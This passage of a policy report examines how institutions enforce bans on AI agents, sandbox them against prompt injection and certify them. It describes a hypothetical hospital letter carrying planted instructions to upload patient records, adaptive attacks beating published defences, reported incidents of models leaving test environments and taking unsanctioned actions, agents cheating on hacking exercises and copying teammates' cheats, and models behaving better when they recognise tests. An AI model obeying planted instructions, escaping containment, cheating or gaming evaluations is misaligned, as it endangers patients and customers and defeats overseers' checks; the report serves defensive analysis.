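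Maor and CyberDesserts both used Censys data at around the same time, yet their results differ eightfold. A looser search could produce the larger number by including old results or counting one machine several times. The lower figure is easier to trust because others can repeat the search, although that search would miss copies on any other port. CyberDesserts reads the drop from 135,000 as evidence that owners responded to warnings. Some probably did, but the counts before and after the drop come from different companies, and an owner who hides an installation from the internet may still be running it.

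None of these figures measures use at work. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a scan from outside misses a standard installation on an office laptop. Many of the exposed copies run on rented cloud servers, which could belong to a bank employee or a hobbyist. About half of those in the 31 March count were on the Chinese clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, almost three weeks after news of the Chinese notices. Their presence there doesn't show that anyone disobeyed, because the notices did not cover private users.

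OpenClaw's developers don't have a reliable count of installations either. Installations check for updates about once a day, but according to OpenClaw's description of the service, these requests don't identify the installation. The developers have designed a way to count installations, but it is not yet running.

### Blocking new installations

A list of permitted programs is the strictest control on a managed computer. The computer blocks anything that is not on the list, including renamed copies of OpenClaw. This works well for a clerk who needs six programs, but less well for software developers, who constantly run new code. OpenClaw runs on Node, a common program for running JavaScript, so a list that permits Node may also allow OpenClaw to run. An agent can also run as an extension in an approved browser unless the institution controls which extensions people may add.

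Device management lets an institution centrally set rules for its computers and phones and make access to work accounts depend on the state of the device. Okta, a company that sells sign-in systems, offers a check that looks for OpenClaw when somebody signs in and can refuse access if it finds the program. The check works only on devices that have a version of Okta's software issued by the employer. To cover other devices, the employer has to refuse sign-ins from any device without that software, which also shuts out staff who work from their own computers.

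A third control, network filtering, blocks connections to chosen addresses. OpenClaw's daily update request includes the program's name and version, so an institution that can read the request can identify the machine, much as the US government spotted Kaspersky's software by its connections to the company. But the user can turn off the update checks. The agent's other traffic is harder to identify because it may go to the same model company as the approved assistant's traffic, and the agent's instructions may arrive through an approved chat app.

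If a copy gets past these controls, the institution has to remove it itself. As Claw Times reported, OpenClaw has no central off switch and no console for managing all of a company's copies.

### Staff who go round the ban

A ministry clerk who cannot install an agent at work can install one at home or on a rented server and give it the password to a work account. A scan of the ministry's network will not find the agent, but the ministry may notice a sign-in from an unfamiliar place, or an account that opens hundreds of files at three in the morning. It can prevent much of this access by accepting sign-ins only from devices it manages. The clerk could still forward documents to a private address and let the agent work on them there, so the ministry would have to detect the forwarding.

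Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported that 66 per cent of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. The survey appears to come from PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures and has a commercial interest in the subject. The figure suggests that breaking workplace rules on AI is common, but it is not a reliable rate for banks or ministries. It also covers chatbots, and pasting text into ChatGPT takes much less effort and trust than giving an agent access to a mailbox. The share of staff who secretly use agents is probably much lower, but there is no good measurement of it.

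### Telling a customer's agent from the customer

Banks have more difficulty enforcing a ban on agents their customers use, because they don't manage the customers' computers and an agent with a customer's password passes the same login check as the customer. Sources told Mills that many banks generally cannot tell whether the customer directed an agent's activity in an account. One executive said their bank also struggled to tell one agent from another.

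Websites have long used detectors that sort visitors into humans and bots by how they type, scroll and move the mouse. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested four such detectors on 1,025 recorded sessions in which the model Claude operated a browser. Three each misclassified 30 to 39 per cent of the sessions as human. The fourth detected every session, but the researchers consider its success fragile because it relied on signals that were not specific to agents.

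When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors caught every agent session, even when the agents' mouse movements were replaced with recordings of real people's. The software operating the browser did not produce the stream of small signals that a physical mouse does, and the detectors picked up on its absence. However, the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, while the agents were filling in forms and reading pages, so some of the difference may come from the task.

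In a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students carry out the same three tasks on a test website: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. The agents jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and several pasted text or typed it implausibly fast. A detector trained on this behaviour made almost no mistakes. It did much worse on a task left out of its training, scoring between 0.63 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Adding technical details of the browser raised those scores above 0.93. But the students used their own computers and the agents ran on a small set of other machines, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the machines. That would help less against a customer's agent, which often runs on the customer's own computer.

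The same researchers switched on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites. The controls fully blocked only one agent, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Large banks can buy stronger tools, so this test does not measure their defences.

None of the seven agents seemed to be trying to hide. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents begin to use websites more like people do. At a bank with a million logins a day, even a good detector that wrongly flags only one person in a thousand would interrupt a thousand genuine customers daily. People who paste passwords or rely on accessibility software may be the most likely to be mistaken for agents.

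Detecting an agent also doesn't establish whether it is acting for the customer, which is the bank's main question. A customer's own agent and a thief's agent with a stolen password may behave identically, because both could be the same product. To tell them apart, the bank needs to know who gave the agent its instructions.

### What happens to people who break the rule?

An employer can discipline staff who break a ban, but punishing them all is impractical if they make up a large share of the office. Managers may not set a good example either. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. The survey finding concerns attitudes, not rule-breaking, but a ban will be hard to enforce if the people responsible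 for it would rather have the tool.

An institution can enforce a ban on its suppliers through contracts and audits. A contract can forbid agents on any system that holds the institution's files and give the institution the right to inspect. Inspections are harder if the contract permits some agents. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, says auditors must test the whole sequence of an agent's actions, including unexpected ones, and not just individual steps such as approving a payment. He also recommends reassessing controls when a company updates the model, connects a new tool or gives the agent a broader task. An annual audit could miss many of these changes.

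A bank can close the account of a customer who shares a password with an agent, but it would lose business by punishing someone who may have done no harm. Suing the agent's maker has become harder in the United States. Amazon had won a court order that stopped Perplexity's agent from shopping on its site for users. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the order, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. It thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking laws, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

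The court was deciding only on a temporary order and one kind of legal claim, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute lets websites bar agents. The ruling does not require a bank to let agents in. A bank can still block them technically and hold customers to its terms of service, but it has less reason to expect that a hacking lawsuit will make an agent's developer cooperate.

### Giving agents their own credentials

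The main alternative to guessing whether a visitor is an AI agent is to let agents identify themselves. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a website should be able to verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the specific action. An agent that logs in with its user's password proves none of this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls that impersonation and proposes delegation instead, in which the agent has a credential that names both the user and the agent.

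*AI Identity* (2026) describes one way to issue such permission. If a customer wants an agent to pay an electricity bill, the process could run as follows:

1. The agent sends a request to the bank's identity system.
2. The system sends a prompt to the phone that the customer has registered.
3. The customer approves the request on the phone.
4. The system gives the agent a token, a digital pass that it presents with the payment.

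The agent never needs the password. If the token identifies the customer and the agent in separate fields, the bank can record which of them took each action and cancel the agent's access without locking out the customer. A thief with only the password could not approve the prompt.

Most of the big US banks allow or plan to allow read-only connections, a simpler version of the same idea in which the bank's own servers enforce the limit. Customers who only want an agent to track their spending would no longer have a reason to share a password, though those who want it to pay their bills still would. This should leave fewer agents for the bank to detect.

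Under a system of delegated credentials, a hijacked agent still holds a genuine token, so the bank would see an authorised agent making a payment the customer never wanted. A tight limit on the amount or the recipient would reduce the damage. Agents also don't have to identify themselves. Wang and colleagues note that four of the seven agents they studied (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) do not use Web Bot Auth, a system that lets agents sign their requests to websites. A bank that offers credentials therefore still has to detect agents that log in with a password instead.

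The standards are unfinished too. *AI Identity* reports that no standard way exists to record a chain of delegation, as when a customer's agent passes part of a job to another agent, and that this is holding back adoption. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking how organisations should identify and authorise agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST staff published design principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but the agency was still collecting comments in November.

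Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a body that develops sign-in standards, says banks are right to limit or exclude agents until such credentials exist. The alliance is working on these credentials, so it has an interest in the argument. But the reasoning is sound for payments, because a bank that cannot identify the agent or its instructions may be unable to reverse the payment.

### From the control room to the banking website

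No study has compared how well bans on agents work in different settings. Judging by what the institution can see and control, the order from easiest to hardest to police is probably:

1. **An isolated control room**, such as one at a power station. Its computers run a short list of programs and have no internet connection, so an agent that depends on an outside model cannot work even if somebody installs it.
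2. **Managed office computers.** Inventories and lists of permitted programs catch most installations. The main gap is agents inside approved browsers and office software.
3. **Software developers' computers.** Developers need to run new code and often have the right to install it, so an agent is hard to separate from their other tools.
4. **Staff's own devices.** The employer can refuse them access to work accounts, but it cannot see what happens to files that staff have already copied.
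5. **Suppliers' systems.** The institution's files sit on computers that another organisation manages, and it learns about agents there only through audits or the supplier's own reports.
6. **A public banking website.** The bank has to admit millions of people on devices it has never inspected, and an agent with the right password looks much like any other customer.

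## How much risk does sandboxing remove?

The US banks that block their customers' agents still run agents of their own, and several now limit what those agents can reach. This sandboxing reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't prevent the hijacking itself or the misuse of access the agent needs for its job. The remaining risk depends on which limits the institution sets and whether software enforces them.

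### A malicious letter in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to handle referral letters from outside clinics. For each letter, the agent looks up the patient, books an appointment and emails the clinic. An attacker sends a letter that contains instructions to collect the records of every patient waiting for heart surgery and upload them to a website. If the agent tries to follow these instructions, a full sandbox has six layers that could still limit the harm.

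Isolation keeps the agent in a container, a walled-off part of a computer with only a few approved connections to the rest of the hospital. If the agent follows an instruction in the letter to run a harmful program, the program can damage the container but should not reach the pharmacy or the scanners. Isolation alone doesn't protect the patient records, because the agent has an approved connection to them.

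Minimum permissions limit what the agent can do through that connection. The records system might let the agent open only one record per letter and see only the patient's contact details and past appointments. The request for every heart patient would then fail. An attacker who knows one patient's name could still put it in the letter and have the agent open that patient's record.

Limits on outbound traffic block every address not on an approved list, so the agent can't upload anything to the attacker's website. But the agent has to send email, and the attacker could ask it to include the patient's details in its reply. The hospital can prevent this by letting the agent email only clinics in the hospital's directory.

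A separate program can hold credentials, such as the password for the records system, and add them to approved requests. A hijacked agent could then misuse its connection while it was running, but it couldn't give the attacker a password to use later from somewhere else.

Human approval is most useful for actions that are hard to undo. The agent might book appointments by itself but leave each email for a clerk to send. A clerk who reads the draft will probably notice medical details that the clinic didn't ask for, but may not read it after approving two hundred harmless drafts that day.

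Logs and a shutdown switch help once something has gone wrong. If the agent cannot alter the log, the hospital can find out whose records it opened and tell those patients. The hospital can also set the agent to stop when it asks for far more records than usual. Staff then need to be able to process referrals by hand.

An attacker can still do harm within these limits. The letter could falsely claim that a patient is an urgent case, so the agent books the next free appointment and somebody who needs it more has to wait. The sandbox allows this because booking appointments is the agent's job.

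### Instructions and enforced limits

The hospital could also give the model a written instruction, such as never to send records outside the hospital. Models usually follow such instructions, but a planted passage may override them. A mail server set to reject unknown addresses will reject them regardless of what the model outputs.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw from March, tested whether the agent would stay within its assigned files when that depended on the model's judgement. It did so in an average of 17 per cent of tests across several models. Even with Claude, which did well overall, the figure was only 33 per cent. These percentages are rough because this part of the analysis had just three scenarios. The paper attributes the low rates to defences that assess the intent of a request rather than whether it crosses a security boundary.

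Ge found other weak limits in OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw didn't check whether add-ons stayed within the permissions they declared. The agent could also overwrite its own logs, so an attacker who hijacked it might be able to erase the evidence. A hospital that installed OpenClaw as supplied would have had to add both protections itself.

Written instructions are still worth having. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant, protected by written rules, that withstood 6,000 attempts to trick it. He also thinks AI companies' efforts to train models against such attacks are working. But he advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

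### Trials with OpenClaw

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) is the study closest to the hospital example. It describes nine OpenClaw agents in use at a technology company that serves large hospital networks. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service. Maiti's design has four layers: isolation, a separate program that holds the credentials, a list of permitted destinations for each agent, and labels that mark outside text as untrusted. Maiti considers the labels the weakest layer because they work only if the model follows them.

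The company was not yet using the whole design. It had added firewalls, tighter file permissions, more logging and written rules against prompt injection. The stronger isolation, the separate credential program and the lists of destinations were still planned as part of a move to a new system. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated versions of the machines cover only about five weeks, from 3 February to 9 March 2026.

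An audit on 11 March found four serious faults on three of the nine machines. One agent had 12 access keys in a start-up file, and others had files of credentials that any program on the machine could read. The company fixed all four faults that day. The audit shows how easily credentials end up where an agent can read them, but it did not test whether the full design would withstand an attack.

Maiti also compared the design with eleven cases from an earlier two-week study in which researchers tried to mislead OpenClaw agents. Maiti claims in the paper's summary that the design covers all eleven, but the detailed table supports this for only eight. The design partly addresses one of the other three, another is the model provider's responsibility, and the last was helpful behaviour that needed no defence. Maiti made the comparison on paper and did not repeat the attacks.

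In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) ran attacks on a version of OpenClaw from late March 2026. When asked to summarise a document, OpenClaw made 15 tools available, though the task needed only one. Their system cut the number to four and checked every action before the agent carried it out. In an automated batch of 500 tasks, 100 of them malicious, the system blocked all 70 attempts to run commands on the computer and all 8 attempts to start further agents. Of the 100 malicious tasks, the system stopped 38 and the model refused another 54. Sidik and Rokach describe the remaining 8 as harmless.

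The system did much worse on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time without the system and 88.9 per cent with it. Sidik and Rokach explain that the system controls which tools an agent uses but does not examine the text those tools return. An attacker who wants a banking agent to pay the wrong person needs only the payment tool, which the agent must have to do its job. The false claim of urgency in the hospital letter works the same way.

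A second model can catch such misuse by comparing each proposed action with the user's original request. In Ge's tests on 1,081 sample actions, models used this way stopped between 93 and 98.5 per cent of the malicious actions that came from planted instructions or poisoned reference material. They were less reliable against malicious add-ons. When Ge combined the check with a sandbox, limited permissions and protected logs in a trial of 100 samples, the system stopped 96 per cent. But Ge assumed the attacker knew nothing about the second model and did not adjust the attack after a failure.

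### Known attacks and new ones

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can keep changing the wording until an attack works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. In the original tests, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of the twelve.

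A filter that does well on known attacks may fail on new ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents running five models, using a program that rewrote each attack over six rounds based only on how often earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a filter that removes text resembling a planted instruction, had stopped every known attack, but on GPT-4o-mini it let through 28 per cent of the rewritten ones.

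Defences that act outside the model held up better. Progent checks each action against rules before the agent carries it out. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts how the agent can use it. In the hospital, a system like CaMeL could block the agent from emailing records to an address that came from the letter, however persuasive the letter was.

The table compares these defences and includes results from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which tested several of them on newly written attacks. The attack rates from Ma and colleagues are for GPT-4o-mini.

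| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Useful work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 28% of new attacks; 52.4% with no defence | Agents complete a quarter to a half fewer tasks | Ma and colleagues |
| PromptArmor | Uses a language model to filter out suspicious text | 7.5%; 17.5% with no defence | 90% of tasks completed | *The Devil is in the Context* |
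| Progent | Checks actions against rules | 7.7% of new attacks; 52.4% with no defence | Completion rate falls by up to 7 percentage points | Ma and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from | 2.5%; 17.5% with no defence | 27.5% of tasks completed | *The Devil is in the Context* |
| CaMeL | As above | None of the kinds it was designed to stop | 77% of tasks completed; 84% with no defence | CaMeL's developers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues |

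CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in both tests, but the amount of useful work it allowed differed greatly. The tests used different tasks, and probably different models. All the rates in *The Devil is in the Context* are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which suggests a test of perhaps 40 cases, so different outcomes on a few tasks would change the rates noticeably. Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, and that it reduced useful work more than any other defence on four of their five models. A hospital would have to measure how much useful work it would lose on its own tasks.

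Narisetty and colleagues tried to beat Progent with an attack written specifically for it. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the tailored attack did no better, at 2.6 per cent. They used one small model and one attack template, and they say a stronger attack might still work.

The risk also depends on how specific the user's request is. With the PIGuard filter in place, new attacks succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user named the action and every detail. The rate rose to 54.2 per cent when the user left the choice of action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An attacker can then plant an instruction that looks like any other item on the list, so a filter finds nothing suspicious. Progent, which restricts the actions themselves, kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for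 every type of request.

### How well models resist by themselves

AI companies also add safeguards and train their models to ignore planted instructions. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its Opus 4.5 model in a web browser succeeded 8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards and 1.4 per cent with them. It called even a rate of 1 per cent a meaningful risk. In a different test, attacks on Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

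The same model can be safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded after 200 tries without safeguards, and 57.1 per cent with them. A hospital therefore can't rely on a figure for the model alone, because its agent may have different tools.

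Results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios against the model GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. Once criminals have similar tools, attacks may therefore succeed more often than they did in human testing.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reported a much harder test in November, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They set 16 cooperating agents to attack models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust, withstanding the first 150 tries in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Argon had withstood 150 tries in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack.

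This test may overstate the danger to a working product. Google had switched off the defences it runs outside the model, and the attackers only had to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to its task. A model might be less likely to send out patient records. Still, Kurakin and colleagues conclude that training the model is probably not enough and that an agent needs several layers of defence.

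### Failures of containment

A sandbox can also fail, or leave open a connection it should have closed. In the July 2026 incident that alarmed the US banks, OpenAI models left a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that month by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had internet access during the test, and in 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

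Both tests measured the models' hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to how often an office agent would escape a sandbox. They do show that an institution has to test the sandbox itself, including with models good at finding its flaws. AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and a hospital's sandbox should meet the same standard.

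### Which risks fall, and at what cost?

Sandboxing probably reduces the risk of hijacking more than it reduces other risks. An attacker who takes over the referral agent needs data, a way to send it out and often a password, and a good sandbox restricts all three. The remaining risk is mostly misuse of actions the agent is allowed to take.

Sandboxing also reduces agent-initiated harm, because a limit on deleting records works just as well against a mistake as against an attack. However, a filter that looks for planted instructions doesn't prevent mistakes, and a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from booking the wrong patient. The evidence on agent-initiated harm is also thinner, since most of the tests used deliberate attacks.

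Sandboxing reduces supplier risk the least. The company that runs the model still receives whatever the agent reads, as it would have in Maiti's full design. A hospital can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, which OpenClaw allows. But models that anyone can download may be easier to hijack. Kurakin and colleagues tested three leading ones, and each withstood the full attack in only 1 scenario out of 100. One of Google's smaller models did equally badly, so the weakness is not limited to downloadable models. A hospital that chose a downloadable model to protect its data from the supplier would need stricter limits on what the agent could do.

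A bank can't sandbox a customer's agent in this way and can only limit what its credentials allow.

Sandboxing usually adds little delay. Maiti estimates that isolation adds 2 to 5 thousandths of a second to each new connection, while the model itself takes between half a second and three seconds to respond. Checking each action with a second model takes longer. Ge's full system needed about a second per action, nearly all of it for that check. A referral that took twenty actions would finish about twenty seconds later, a delay that hardly matters when the appointment is next month. CaMeL increases the cost of running the model because it has to process nearly three times as much text.

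Wrongly blocked work is a bigger problem. Ge reduced false alarms by having a second model review the first one's decisions, but the system still stopped between 1.9 and 6.7 per cent of legitimate actions. At a thousand legitimate actions a day, staff would have to sort out 19 to 67 false alarms. Most alarms would be false because real attacks are rare. Ge calculates that if 1 action in 100 were malicious, fewer than a quarter of the alarms from the best model an institution could run itself would be genuine.

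Staff time may well be the largest cost, though good figures are hard to find. A clerk who spent one minute checking each of 300 draft emails a day would need five hours. Technical staff also have to maintain the sandbox. Maiti notes that lists of permitted destinations need updating when outside services change their internet addresses, and that developers sometimes need temporary exceptions. The nine agents' machines had also ended up with different software versions and security settings, so somebody had to keep checking them. The company gave that job to another OpenClaw agent with access to all nine machines, and Maiti acknowledges that this access made it the most valuable target.

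How much useful function an agent loses in a sandbox depends on its job. The referral agent would lose little from tight limits, because nearly every letter requires the same few actions. An agent that handles whatever arrives in a manager's inbox would lose much more, because nobody can list in advance everything it will need to do.

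## What can certification establish about an AI agent?

A hospital that sandboxes its referral agent still has to test whether the sandbox works, and few hospitals can run hundreds of attacks on their own software. An outside certifier could do much of that testing once for many customers. As of the end of 2026, a certificate can establish that one version of an agent passed certain tests, or that its maker follows certain procedures. The certificate is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave with the access a particular hospital gives it.

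### How certification works

Certification starts with a published standard, which lists what a product or organisation must do. An assessor, whom the applicant usually pays, checks documents, runs tests and reports any shortcomings. If the result is good enough, a certification body issues a certificate that states its scope (what the assessor examined) and an expiry date. Before that date, the assessor returns for smaller checks, known as surveillance. The body can withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the standard.

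For the referral agent, an assessor could examine the product, its maker or the hospital's own installation. A product certificate might confirm that version 3.2, with its default settings, resisted a set of planted instructions. A management certificate would cover how the maker reviews changes and investigates incidents, but a company with good procedures can still sell a flawed agent. A deployment certificate would cover the agent as it runs at the hospital, connected to the hospital's patient records and mail server. This certificate would be closest to what the hospital needs to know, but also the most expensive, because the assessor has to repeat much of the work at every hospital.

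FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services, gives an idea of how much work certification takes. A company that wants to sell online document storage to federal agencies must document how it meets the required security controls, of which there are 323 if the service will hold moderately sensitive data. An accredited assessor tests the controls, and officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After that, the company must scan for weaknesses every month and have an assessor test the service again every year.

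FedRAMP authorisation has often taken a year or more, though the programme began testing a faster, more automated route in 2025. For a 2024 GAO review, agencies and cloud companies gave cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Authorisation also does not ensure that an agency uses the service securely. An agency could give every employee administrator rights, so each agency also has to approve its own use of the service.

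### What exists for agents at the end of 2026

Most official work on agents is guidance or planning. Two of the schemes below lead to a certificate, and private or international bodies run both.

| Scheme | What it covers | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's work on agent standards | Security, identity and authorisation of agents | Guidance, still in development |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | How organisations deploy agents | Voluntary guidance |
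| China's Opinions, May 2026 | Plans for standards, testing and certification | No certificate so far |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI | A three-year certificate with yearly surveillance |
| AIUC-1, a private American standard | An agent product and its maker's controls | A one-year certificate with repeated testing |
| Illinois law on frontier AI | Large developers of the most advanced models | Compulsory yearly audits from 2028 |

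Singapore's framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it and to make specific people accountable for it. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) calls this a bottom-up approach and contrasts it with China's top-down one. The Chinese Opinions go further towards certification, at least on paper, because they include "trustworthy certification" (in Sinocism's translation) among the subjects that new standards should cover. That standard has not been written yet, so a Chinese bank that wanted a certified agent would have to wait for it.

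A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without anyone having tested its agent by attacking it, because the standard covers how the company manages AI. The AIUC-1 standard does require technical tests, repeated at least every three months. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. It therefore has a commercial reason to issue many certificates, but insurers that rely on weak ones would lose money on claims, which should make the tests stricter.

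An Illinois law described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) will be the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. It applies to the companies that train the models, so it does not require an audit of an agent that a hospital builds on one of them.

### Updates after the test

Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.5 to 5.5 in about a year, so if certifying an agent took a year, its model could be superseded before the certificate was issued. The maker may also change the scaffolding, and the customer may add tools.

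A standard can require a new assessment after any significant change, but someone has to decide which changes are significant. With ordinary software, an assessor can read the code that the maker altered. A newly trained model has no comparable record of what changed, and its behaviour may differ on tasks that seem unrelated to the purpose of the update. The safest rule is to rerun all the tests for every new model.

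That is feasible if the tests are automated. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the American AI security company Gray Swan, already covers new models as they come out. Interviews, document reviews and site visits are harder to speed up. A certificate that lapsed with every update would also give customers a reason to postpone security fixes, so a scheme for agents probably needs to allow urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards.

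### The customer's choices

How an agent behaves also depends on what the customer connects to it and tells it to do. Certification had the same problem before AI agents. Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified in October 2002 under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products. The requirements it met assumed a well-managed group of non-hostile users. An office that connected the system to the internet did not meet that assumption, even though it was running a certified product.

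Even the wording of an agent's instructions can change its test results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and looked for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 per cent with the ordinary instructions to 8.5 per cent with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. But four models cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions. An assessor who tests an agent with one wording could therefore seriously misjudge how it will behave for a customer who uses another.

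An agent's behaviour can also depend on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with more than 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If a hospital runs a dozen agents that read each other's work, a certificate based on testing one agent alone may be a poor guide to how the group will behave.

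The certificate can deal with part of this by stating the conditions under which it applies. It might cover the referral agent only while the agent is limited to opening one record per letter and emailing clinics in the hospital's directory. The hospital would then know that the certificate no longer applies if it connects the agent to the pharmacy system. A narrow scope makes the certificate more reliable but less useful to a hospital that wants the agent to do other jobs.

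### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test. If they also behave better in those situations, tests will make them seem better behaved than they are in actual use.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed the July 2026 scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people, newer Claude models attacked less often and mentioned more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An assessor would record the same good score in either case, but a hospital using the agent would benefit only if better training explained it.

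Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is also hard to tell whether developers have simply trained their models to do well on the published tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but a model might still recognise an artificial scenario it has never seen.

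One partial solution is to build tests from real work, for instance by replaying last month's referral letters with a few planted instructions added. Another is to keep checking the agent after deployment, when it is handling real letters. This monitoring matters more for an agent than for a product that behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's models

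METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews show how much skilled assessors could confirm about some of the most advanced models. They are not certifications, because no published standard defines a pass.

In its August report, Anthropic argued that misalignment in the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect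 a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version of its report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank that relied on the published report would have had too favourable a view of that monitoring.

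More access can help. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which dealt with the danger that AI speeds up research too much. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

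An assessor can also find plain mistakes. In a review published in May, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

Preparing for an assessor can be useful in itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet when it should not have. The company found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering records for METR in August, it noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

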